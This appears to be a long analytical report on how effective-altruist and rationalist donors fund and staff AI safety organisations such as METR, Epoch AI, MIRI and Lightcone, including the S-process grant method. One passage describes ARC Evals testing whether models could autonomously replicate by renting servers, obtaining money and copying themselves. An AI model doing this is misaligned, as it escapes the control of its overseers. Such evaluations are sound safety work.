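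A later accusation concerned Jason Matheny, founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. He and these staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor, and some people called this a conflict of interest.

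The accusation supports the claim that EA-linked money helped to place people near power. It is weaker evidence that anyone was acting on behalf of Anthropic, a start-up launched in 2021, because staff and a company can favour the same policy when they worry about the same danger. Matheny left the White House more than a year before the American institute existed, so the episode can't show who staffs the institute.

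Policy fellowships attract similar complaints. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service used money from Open Philanthropy to pay for fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon presents itself as nonpartisan and says it doesn't tell fellows what to recommend. Even if it doesn't, a funder can still have influence by helping to decide which kinds of expert an overworked office can hire.

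In Washington, people can now lose a job over ties like these. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. SAN reported that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his connection to Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that a department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. SAN's explanation is plausible, since Hegseth had attacked Anthropic over EA two months earlier.

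Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director. Removing people with ties to Anthropic may have made the centre more independent of EA's social world, but it has also lost two directors in a year when it badly needed leadership.

### How the Alignment Project mixes its money

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund that pools government, company and philanthropic money for research. It launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The first backers included Canada's safety institute, UKRI, ARIA, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, according to AISI. In February 2026, AISI added £12 million from OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's safety institute, AISTOF and others.

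On 20 February, the UK government announced the first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries. The fund totals £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the new money. Without it, the fund could have supported about twelve fewer teams.

OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence how AISI selected projects and only let AISI fund more of those that experts had already vetted. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps to administer the grant. The research covers fields as different as cryptography, game theory and cognitive science, which gives academics with no previous connection to AI safety a reason to apply.

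No breakdown by donor is available, as Manifund notes, so outsiders can't calculate the EA-linked share. AISTOF is EA-linked in the broad sense, and Anthropic in the middle sense. The Alignment Project's private donors rely on a government body to assess applicants, and their money goes to the ones it chooses. This reverses the usual relationship. The family foundation that supports Larkfield, the invented testing institute, for example, relies on Coefficient to assess applicants.

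A different worry is that AISI tests the models of companies that contribute to its fund. OpenAI's grant equals about 8% of AISI's 2025/26 budget and goes to outside researchers, so the threat of losing it would put little pressure on the people doing the tests. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab may be more exposed. The government is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, but a lab that builds its work around them will find it expensive to change suppliers.

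## Who founded and first funded AI safety organisations

Nonprofits began testing AI models before governments did, and EA-linked donors initially funded most of those nonprofits. Of twelve prominent AI safety organisations, nine got their first large sums from funders that were EA-linked in the middle sense, mainly Open Philanthropy. Their funding sources have since diverged. METR, which now assesses the largest developers, has found many donors outside EA, while about 96% of the donations that Epoch AI lists came from Coefficient Giving.

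### Twelve organisations compared

Anyone can repeat this comparison with a different list by recording where each organisation's founders had worked, who made its first large grant, who funds it now and what it says about EA. Of these, present funding is the best evidence of dependence.

Of the twelve organisations, GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) study policy. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Guidelight examine AI models or the companies that build them. Redwood Research, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and Resolution work mainly on technical safety, and Epoch AI measures AI progress.

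| Organisation | Began | Where founders had worked | First large funder | Latest known grant from Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 2018 | Yale and Oxford universities | Open Philanthropy | No figure |
| CSET | 2019 | US intelligence research | Open Philanthropy | No figure |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | MIRI and technology companies | Open Philanthropy | Over $70 million for two years |
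| METR | 2022 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Its parent nonprofit, then the Audacious Project | Coefficient isn't on its donor list |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Machine learning at Berkeley | FTX and Open Philanthropy | No figure |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | Machine learning at Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $28.7 million for three years |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Aberdeen and Cambridge universities | Open Philanthropy | $68 million for three years |
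| Apollo Research | 2023 | Tübingen University and Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | No figure |
| IAPS | 2023 | Rethink Priorities, an EA research group | Open Philanthropy | No figure |
| Transluce | 2024 | Berkeley and MIT | Schmidt Sciences | No figure |
| Guidelight | By 2026 | OpenAI, CSET and Longview | Unclear | No figure |
| Resolution | By 2026 | Unclear | Coefficient Giving | $160 million |

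"No figure" doesn't mean Coefficient gives nothing. The FAR.AI amount comes from Longterm Wiki (2026), an online database that dates the grant to September 2025 and says it was meant to expand the group's research team.

None of the twelve organisations in the table has "effective altruism" in its name, and METR and Epoch explain their purposes without mentioning it. But at least nine of the twelve would count as EA organisations if classified by their first funders.

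### METR's start inside the Alignment Research Center

METR began as ARC Evals, a project run by Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, the podcaster Daniel Filan (2024) introduced her as a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who had tested whether debates between AI systems could make them safer. On its old home page, ARC Evals named two advisers, Christiano and Karnofsky, and said it worked largely apart from the rest of ARC.

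The project's first partners were OpenAI and Anthropic. It tested whether their models could "replicate autonomously", meaning keep running on a rented server, get money and use it to make more copies of themselves. Staff had a model repeatedly choose an action, such as running code or sending an email, and then showed it the result. If an action might do real harm, they faked the result. For example, a researcher would intercept a model's email and write the reply. The best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps.

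METR's ties to EA were close in those years. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for ARC in 2022. The next year Longview recommended $220,000 for the evaluation project from its public fund, according to Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals*. Karnofsky advised the project while he was at Open Philanthropy and married to the president of Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models it tested. METR's staff page *Holden Karnofsky* now lists him as a former unpaid adviser and discloses that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

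### Who pays METR now

The project left ARC at the end of 2023 and became a separate nonprofit, METR. In October 2024, METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organisation TED. The money was part of a $38 million grant for joint work with RAND, an American research institute, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The group's donors include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, none of whom came from EA, though METR didn't say which of them had funded this grant.

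Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, lists METR's annual budget as about $8.2 million, so the grant alone would have covered about two years. The grant still had some connection to EA networks, since RAND's president at the time, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money.

METR now names twelve institutions and pooled funds among its supporters. Longview and Effektiv Spenden, a German charity that advises donors on effective giving, are EA-linked in the middle sense, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is EA-linked in the broad sense. The other nine are the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, Astralis, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Packard, Sijbrandij, LaCentra-Sumerlin and Expa.org foundations. METR also thanks individual donors, including some from the trading firm Jane Street,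 and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR names twelve donors, three of them EA-linked, but gives no amounts, so those three could account for much more or much less than a quarter of the money. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, isn't on the list. The list is incomplete, and Coefficient's money could still reach METR through a pooled fund, but METR would be unlikely to leave Coefficient out if it were a major direct donor. If all the EA-linked donors left, METR would probably cut back and keep operating.

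Some EA members already think METR can manage without their money. When Barnes appealed for donations on the EA Forum in 2025, one reader replied that METR probably wasn't the best choice for individual EA donors. The reader cited the Audacious grant as evidence that METR could raise money from donors outside EA. EA members considered that money especially valuable because they thought those donors would otherwise spend it less well.

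### METR's rules on company money

METR has also become stricter about donations from AI companies' employees. In her appeal in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said that METR had never taken payment from leading developers for running evaluations. She was open to donations from their employees, provided senior decision-makers didn't give and these donations stayed below half of METR's funding. METR now refuses all donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

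Under this rule, METR can't accept stock that current Anthropic employees have pledged to charity. That stock may become the largest new source of money for AI safety, so avoiding dependence on the companies it assesses increases METR's need for its existing donors, some of whom are linked to EA. Barnes also wrote that METR's main difficulty was hiring people who could work at these companies instead, where salaries were rising fast.

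METR accepts free use of the companies' models, for research as well as for evaluations, and it needs their permission to see anything that isn't public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. Anthropic says an evaluator should have no equity in the company it evaluates and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of that standard, but its operational independence is less clear because it needs the companies' permission to do its work.

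Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes this point about the whole profession. He examined the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations whose members include METR and Transluce. In his reading, the rules don't cover an evaluator's fear of losing future access, recent jobs at a company, past consulting or pending job offers, and they let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company under review and offers him a job during the evaluation.

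METR has so far been willing to criticise the company that gives it the most access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. After seeing unpublished material from Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. Eight months later Anthropic gave METR more access. A captured evaluator would be expected to publish the opposite conclusion, though one case can't rule out subtler pressure.

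### Where METR's staff came from

METR's staff have changed less than its donors. Someone who hires for METR recently said that only two or three of its employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. An experienced member of the field disagreed, because they recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years.

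The two counts differ mostly because the hirer left out students, summer fellows, grantmakers and people in policy. The wider count is more useful for questions about EA because it includes people such as Kit Harris, who spent seven years at Longview, and Jasmine Dhaliwal, who was Open Philanthropy's chief of staff for a year. Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy grantmaker who has advised Schmidt Sciences, is now on METR's technical staff.

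By the tests set out earlier, METR is now fairly independent of EA in its funding but much less so in its recruitment. An organisation's donors can change within a year, but if it needs people with rare experience, it will keep hiring from the places where they gained it.

### Epoch AI takes the opposite course

Epoch AI collects data on chips, training runs and model performance, and many people outside the safety field use its figures. It publishes the best records of any organisation in the table. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those with a stated amount total about $50.1 million since 2022. Coefficient gave $47.8 million of that. The other donors gave a total of $2.2 million, including $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

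Coefficient's donations have also grown, from $2 million in 2022 to $8.6 million in 2025 and $26.1 million in 2026. The largest entry, $22.7 million in October 2026, is almost exactly a third of the three-year, $68 million grant, so it is probably the first instalment.

Epoch also has income besides donations, so Coefficient's share of its total budget is smaller than its share of donations, by an unknown amount. Epoch built the difficult mathematics test FrontierMath for OpenAI, evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and advised the investment firm Bridgewater. It also keeps part of its savings in AI and semiconductor stocks. If Coefficient stopped funding it, Epoch would lose nearly all its donations and would have to shrink or rely on contracts, many of them from the companies it studies.

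Epoch depends financially on its main donor, the EA-linked Coefficient, but there is little sign that Coefficient dictates what Epoch's staff think. Epoch takes no position on AI policy, and says its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world. It acknowledges that some of its projects may speed AI up. In 2025 three of its researchers dismayed many people in AI safety by leaving to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Coefficient made its largest grant to Epoch after that. It could still shape Epoch's work by choosing which projects to expand. In March 2026, for instance, it gave $2.7 million for a public tracker of data centres.

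### The Center for AI Safety as a hard case

Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and directs it, has one of the strongest records in mainstream machine learning of anyone in AI safety. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he led the work on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that companies used for years to compare language models. In 2023 the centre organised the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

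Hendrycks has credited 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation, with steering him towards AI safety, though he has denied being an advocate of EA. FTX paid his Center for AI Safety $6.5 million in 2022, and Open Philanthropy made it large grants in its first years. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), a profile on a personal blog, reports that critics cite $6.6 million he received from EA organisations. That figure probably excludes the FTX money, because including it would leave only about $0.1 million for Open Philanthropy's grants.

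The same critics object that Hendrycks advises xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while presenting himself as a neutral researcher. That is a reasonable worry about his independence from the AI industry, but it is unrelated to EA.

In September 2026 Hendrycks criticised EA's moral ideas in *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers, and in particular total utilitarianism. This is the theory that the best action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing across all beings that can feel. It gives no preference to humans. If AI systems were conscious and could produce more happiness than people from the same electricity, the theory would imply giving them the resources, and could ultimately imply replacing humanity.

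Suppose voters decided to keep AI systems under human control forever. The essay argues that a utilitarian who expected AI to create vastly more wellbeing might see that decision as a terrible loss, and might risk human survival to reverse it. It therefore calls utilitarian influence in the AI industry a "severe insider threat" and suggests that the government might one day block it. The essay doesn't claim that people at AI companies want human extinction, and allows that none of those it names would endorse it. As an alternative to utilitarianism, it proposes "Eigenism", under which people care more about those to whom they are more closely connected.

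The essay's philosophical argument is better than its evidence about the companies. It names Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Amanda Askell, and supports its claim mostly with roots in EA, a shared house and two marriages. Those ties are real, but they don't show that any of the three accepts total utilitarianism, let alone would act on it against a democratic vote. MacAskill's definition of EA doesn't require that theory. The essay also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI would be morally superior. This is one man's guess about the whole profession, most of which has no tie to EA.

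EA members gave mixed replies. In the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, the person who shared the essay called it a fair and well-informed criticism, without agreeing with its conclusions. One commenter answered that EA is "almost obsessively" worried about human extinction. Another thought Hendrycks had assumed that impartiality must be wrong because its conclusions are unpleasant, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked them too. A third argued that even someone who wanted a happy AI civilisation would first need to solve alignment, because a misaligned system would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of wellbeing.

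The centre's beginnings count as "EA-linked" under any definition based on money. But its director now believes that AI could destroy humanity and that a moral theory popular within EA makes this more likely. He therefore shows that someone who rejects EA's outlook can hold the safety field's central belief. His essay is also evidence against the idea that early EA funding creates lasting loyalty. It would be stronger evidence if Coefficient had been paying a large part of the centre's budget when he published it, because criticising a current donor is much riskier than criticising a former one.

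### Before and after 2023

If AI safety were leaving EA, organisations founded after ChatGPT made AI risk a public issue should have weaker ties to EA than older ones. The table supports this only modestly. Six of the seven organisations that began before 2023 got their first large sums from funders that were EA-linked in the middle sense, and the seventh, METR, did too if Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC count. Three of the five later organisations also did, and Guidelight's case is unclear.

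Five organisations are too few to show a trend. If Guidelight's first funding was EA-linked, the later figure would rise from 60% to 80%. The table also covers well-known organisations, and newcomers become well known in this field partly by winning large grants, usually from Coefficient. The table is therefore less likely to include a small university group funded by a science agency.

Transluce is the best example of a newer kind of organisation. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, founded it in 2024 to build open tools for understanding AI models, with early support from Schmidt Sciences. It still has older ties through Steinhardt, who once advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and was one of Hendrycks's doctoral supervisors.

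IAPS grew out of Rethink Priorities. Its origins are more plainly EA than those of CSET, which a former head of an American intelligence research agency founded four years earlier. Resolution, one of the newest organisations, has received Coefficient's largest ever AI safety grant, so a recent founding date is a poor guide to whether an organisation depends on EA. METR and Epoch began in the same year with overlapping supporters, but their finances now differ more than those of the older and newer groups do.

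### Shared control or a small field?

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) describes the ties between these organisations as a single structure in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move among all three. His main example is Page Hedley, who co-founded and runs Guidelight. Hedley had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a researcher at CSET and the head of Longview's AI programme, and had co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, another group with EA funding. Bak-Coleman also notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

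Such overlaps would also appear in a small field with no common control. If a field has eight employers and each experienced person has worked at two of them, chosen at random, two people have a 46% chance of sharing at least one past employer (1 − 6/8 × 5/7). With forty employers, the chance is 10%. AI safety before 2023 was much closer to the first case, so a shared employer from those years is weak evidence that two founders act together.

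Other funders and recruits were also scarce. In the 2024 interview, Filan remarked that people worried about existential risk seemed more interested than academics in building careful tests of AI models. Barnes agreed in part. She said the work involved a lot of tedious checking, that universities gave a fair amount of credit for a hasty version, and that her side found it easier to get money to pay large numbers of human testers. On this account, EA donors funded the early evaluators, and the evaluators accepted the money, because few others wanted to fund the work.

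If EA funders controlled these organisations, the funders would presumably resist outside money or keep some hold over decisions once other donors arrived. If the organisations had simply lacked alternatives, they would diversify when they could. METR did diversify, and parted from an adviser who had been central to EA. Apollo, Epoch and IAPS all started under the legal umbrella of Rethink Priorities, which handled payroll and accounts for new projects. Epoch has since become a separate nonprofit, which is also more consistent with needing those services than with being controlled by its funders.

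But in a small field, funders can gain control over organisations without anyone intending it. Redwood's latest grant from Coefficient is worth about $35 million a year. Replacing it would take more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to the whole field in 2025. A director in that position can notice what the donor likes without being told, and a funder that pays for several organisations can influence which of them compete, merge or disappear. Shared founders are poor evidence of this influence. Better evidence would be the projects that organisations drop after a grantmaker loses interest, or the applications they never write, but outsiders rarely see either.

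Bak-Coleman would reply that public trust matters as well as actual control. An evaluator's work is useful only if people believe it, and the test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to investors in oil companies funding the groups that inspect those companies. The comparison is fair as a question of public trust, and a history of good behaviour won't fully resolve the concern. Organisations could address more of it by listing donors and amounts by year, as Epoch does, and by also disclosing their senior staff's past employers and their donors' holdings in AI companies.

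## The rationalist community as a separate source

Some of the people who built the AI safety field learned to worry about AI from the rationalist community, before effective altruism had a name. Rationalists try to form accurate beliefs and act on them. They have their own institutions and at least one very large donor, Jaan Tallinn. If they are independent of effective altruism, the field has long had a second source of money and ideas.

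### Older than EA

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, nine years before Giving What We Can launched. He first wanted to build a superhuman AI himself. Transformer's *Book Review* recounts that he soon realised such a system could be deadly and very hard to control, and turned to making it safe. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

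The community grew out of blogs. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote for Overcoming Bias, which Rao dates to 2006 or 2007. For about two years Yudkowsky posted there almost daily on probability, common errors of reasoning and the dangers of AI. In 2009 he moved to LessWrong, a new site where readers could publish too. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches this kind of reasoning in workshops, opened in 2012, so it is no older than EA.

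Tallinn, one of the field's largest donors, came to AI risk through the rationalists. He read Yudkowsky's essays in about 2009, when EA barely existed, and began giving to Yudkowsky's institute.

### Shared habits, different aims

Rationalists and effective altruists both like to put numbers on their beliefs and to follow an argument to a strange conclusion. Many people belong to both groups, and the EA Forum runs on software written for LessWrong.

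Effective altruism and rationalism differ in their aims and their ethics. Effective altruists want to do the most good and compare causes to find out how, while rationalists want to think well, which doesn't require giving to charity. MacAskill's definition of EA counts everyone's wellbeing equally, whereas rationalism requires no moral theory. Many rationalists reason like utilitarians, but Yudkowsky has long argued that a good future depends on many values, such as love, novelty and freedom, and that losing even one could ruin it.

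The groups also differ in temperament. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the announcement as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. EA's central organisations rarely talk like this and worry more about their reputation. Caleb Parikh, who ran the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that many of the grants he was most excited about created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that over time he had let this limit which grants he would consider.

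### Who has paid for MIRI

The investor Peter Thiel was MIRI's best-known early donor. By 2015 MIRI was also asking EA members for donations. Soares (2015), then its executive director, announced its summer fundraiser on the EA Forum, and 263 people gave $631,957, an average of about $2,400.

Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) — Total Funding Raised* (2026). The same entry lists about $15 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The site marks the entry as unverifiable, and the entry probably merges Buterin's gift with a larger one from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. Gifts from 2020 and 2021 let MIRI go six years without a fundraiser, according to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025).

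MIRI drew down its savings during those years. In 2024 it took in $1.5 million, spent $6.5 million and had $15.2 million left in net assets, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Revenue* (2026) and the site's entries on spending and net assets. MIRI (2025) says it concentrated on technical research until about 2022 and has since turned to warning the public about the race to build superintelligent AI.

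In December 2025 MIRI asked for $6 million. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $1.8 million from small donors, plus $1.6 million in matching funds from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). MIRI had expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve before counting the fundraiser. With the $3.4 million added, its reserves would have covered about 20 months of its planned $8 million annual budget, a little short of the two years it aims for.

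Then Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million, enough to extend those 20 months to almost three years. MIRI's largest known recent donor was once again linked to EA. But MIRI had already survived for about five years without a new grant from Open Philanthropy, and it would have had time to look for other donors if Moskovitz had refused. Few AI safety nonprofits have shown this degree of financial independence from EA in practice.

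### Who has paid for Lightcone

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Its head, Oliver Habryka, used to work at the Centre for Effective Altruism and helped manage the LTFF. Lightcone received $4.5 million in September 2022 and $3 million in October 2023, according to what appears to be a list of Open Philanthropy's grants in Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. The support ended after Good Ventures withdrew from rationalist community-building in 2024.

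Tallinn continued to support Lightcone. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $410,000 for Lightcone, which then received its money through the Center for Applied Rationality. Two years later, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* listed $1.3 million, of which $500,000 depended on Lightcone finding matching donations. These sums don't replace $7.5 million from Open Philanthropy. But a company owned by Tallinn had also lent $20 million for the purchase of Lighthaven, according to a complaint by the administrators of FTX, who were suing to recover money the exchange had given to the Center for Applied Rationality.

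Losing Good Ventures' funding hurt Lightcone but didn't close it. Losing Tallinn's support would probably be more dangerous, because he is a major donor and also owns Lightcone's main lender.

### How the S-process divides Tallinn's money

SFF chooses Tallinn's grants through the S-process, short for "simulation process", rather than through a hired staff. A funder invites several people, called recommenders, to study the applications. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. The curve normally falls, because a group spends its first money on its best ideas. A computer then simulates the recommenders taking turns, each giving a small sum to the applicant for whom they think the next dollar would do the most good, until the money runs out.

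Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $300,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. The applicants are Larkfield, the invented testing institute, and Fenwick, a group, also invented, that studies the theory of AI. The numbers are each recommender's estimates of the good done per dollar.

| Next $100,000 to go to | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, first | 10 | 7 |
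| Larkfield, second | 8 | 4 |
| Larkfield, third | 5 | 2 |
| Larkfield, fourth | 3 | 1 |
| Fenwick, first | 1 | 9 |
| Fenwick, second | 0 | 6 |
| Fenwick, third | 0 | 3 |
| Fenwick, fourth | 0 | 1 |

Ana starts with Larkfield (10), and Ben chooses Fenwick (9). Ana gives Larkfield its second $100,000 (8). Ben compares Larkfield's third step (2) with Fenwick's second (6) and picks Fenwick. Ana funds Larkfield again (5), and Ben, choosing between Larkfield (1) and Fenwick (3), gives Fenwick his last $100,000. Each group ends up with $300,000.

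Fenwick does well even though Ana thinks it is nearly worthless. If the computer had averaged the two columns and funded the six best steps, Larkfield would have received $400,000 and Fenwick $200,000. Ben also gets more of what he wants because Ana is there. On his own, he would have given Larkfield $100,000 of his own money, but Ana has already paid for the part he valued most.

The funder keeps control by deciding how much each recommender can allocate. If Tallinn trusted Ana more and let her allocate $400,000 and Ben $200,000, Fenwick would lose $100,000. Tallinn also chooses the recommenders, draws similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each, and can change the final amounts.

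MIRI's 2025 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund shows how much a few enthusiastic recommenders can do. The recommenders worked in three tracks. Two of MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, sat on the main track, but recommenders can't fund groups in which they have a conflict of interest, and that track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. The three people on the "freedom" track recommended $1.56 million, 97% of MIRI's total. The fund added an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's curves, but it directed only about a tenth of the round's $34.3 million.

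Tallinn has used this method to consult people well outside the rationalist community. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander among that year's recommenders. In 2025 a "fairness" track brought in academics who study the social effects of AI, though it directed only $1.8 million. Tallinn also gives some people budgets to spend without waiting for a round. The computer scientist Aaronson received $200,000 to give to charities of his choice. SFF's grants have been varied, going to METR, to a longevity charity and to campaigners for the legal rights of rivers.

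### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Habryka opened the S-process to other donors through Lightcone Commons. When two funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has $2 million and the other $1 million, and both want to give a group up to $90,000, they pay $60,000 and $30,000. No funder can veto another's grant. Evaluators receive 2% of the money given on their advice, and the platform takes 3% (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*).

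Habryka expected the following contributions to the first round.

| Funder | Planned amount ($ million) | Tie to EA |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 10 | Funds EA groups through SFF |
| Dustin Moskovitz | 5 | Publicly adopted EA |
| Two anonymous donors | 5 | Unknown |
| LTFF | 2 | Part of EA Funds |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | 2 | Parikh runs it |
| Two smaller donors | 0.3 | Unclear |
| **Total** | **24.3** | |

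Tallinn promised his $10 million on the condition that other donors gave $10 million too. If Moskovitz, the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund had all withdrawn, the remaining donors would have offered only $5.3 million besides Tallinn's $10 million, and he would have been free to withdraw. Losing Moskovitz alone would have reduced the other donors' planned total to $9.3 million. The anonymous donors might have given more to close such a small gap, and Tallinn might have waived his condition. Still, the largest rationalist donor had tied his contribution to money that came partly from EA.

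*Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund chose to send up to three-quarters of its remaining balance mainly through the platform. The fund's managers, including Habryka, will help decide where the money goes. The other confirmed evaluators include Yudkowsky, Soares and Mowshowitz. In the first round, then, rationalists provide most of the advice on distributing money that comes in large part from EA-linked donors.

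The platform could make the field less dependent on both groups if outsiders join. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, hopes that people made rich by Anthropic and OpenAI, and eventually mainstream foundations, will use it. Funders can bring their own evaluators, so they needn't adopt rationalist views. But Habryka advises funders who don't already trust an evaluator to spend about ten hours reading the evaluators' work, or about 50 hours if they want to choose grants themselves. Busy donors will be tempted to rely on the evaluators already on the platform.

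### An argument about extinction

Rationalists and EA leaders can share donors and still disagree about AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. They argue that nobody can reliably choose what an AI will want, because developers train these systems instead of designing them piece by piece. They compare this to evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes, yet humans invented birth control. They think a superintelligent AI could develop equally unexpected goals and would probably kill everyone in pursuing them, so they want governments to agree internationally to stop the race to build one.

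MacAskill reviewed the book on X and was disappointed. He thought its comparison with evolution exaggerated the difficulty of alignment, because AI developers have tools that evolution lacked. He also thought the book skipped the most important period, when AI is about as capable as people. He argued that humans could use those systems to help align slightly better ones, and so on. He considered a global halt very unlikely and possibly harmful, since it could let companies that are behind catch up, leaving more competitors when the race resumed.

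In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Rob Bensinger accepted that developers have better tools than evolution but thought these tools very unlikely to be enough in a race. He compared the benefit of gradual progress to that of driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He also wrote that MacAskill's optimism seemed to rest on several disputed assumptions at once. Even a 90% chance that all of them were true would be too low, he argued, because nobody would put their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

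Bensinger had partly misread MacAskill. In a reply under the post, MacAskill said the world should have the option to slow AI down and that the present situation was crazy. He has put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at between 1% and 10%, and favours many measures that each help a little. He was unsure whether slowing AI development immediately would be good. He leaned towards thinking that speeding it up was mildly good, partly because society would start paying attention sooner, a view that probably no one at MIRI shares.

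MacAskill also said he had tried to recruit a donor who could have doubled AI safety philanthropy. The person took AI risk seriously but assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they thought was a dumb idea. MacAskill suspected that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a big part of the reason for this assumption. If he was right, the rationalists' public campaign may have driven away a donor who could have made the field much less dependent on Moskovitz.

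The dispute is good evidence that EA does not dictate what rationalists believe, or the reverse. One of EA's founders publicly rejected the conclusion that matters most to MIRI, and MIRI's staff argued back. But the disagreement isn't simply between the two communities. Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, praised the book's first two parts but would tell readers to skip the third. Mowshowitz admired the book but also thought its authors were overconfident. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, called it less coherent than their earlier writing.

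The opponents also argue in much the same way. Bensinger supported his case with Paul Christiano's published probabilities for a sudden jump in AI abilities. Christiano had said he might raise them from 30% to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he then lost. Rao would place both sides in his "EA formation", because they share most of the model behind their numbers even though they disagree about the numbers. Their conclusions are independent, but few people on either side would agree with an outsider who doubted that model.

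### One network or two?

The best evidence that the rationalist and effective altruist communities form one network is that money and people have moved freely between them. SFF's announcement of its second 2023 round listed $405,000 of Tallinn's money for three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism and about $760,000 for the LTFF. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reports that the LTFF had asked SFF for $1–1.5 million to fill a budget gap.

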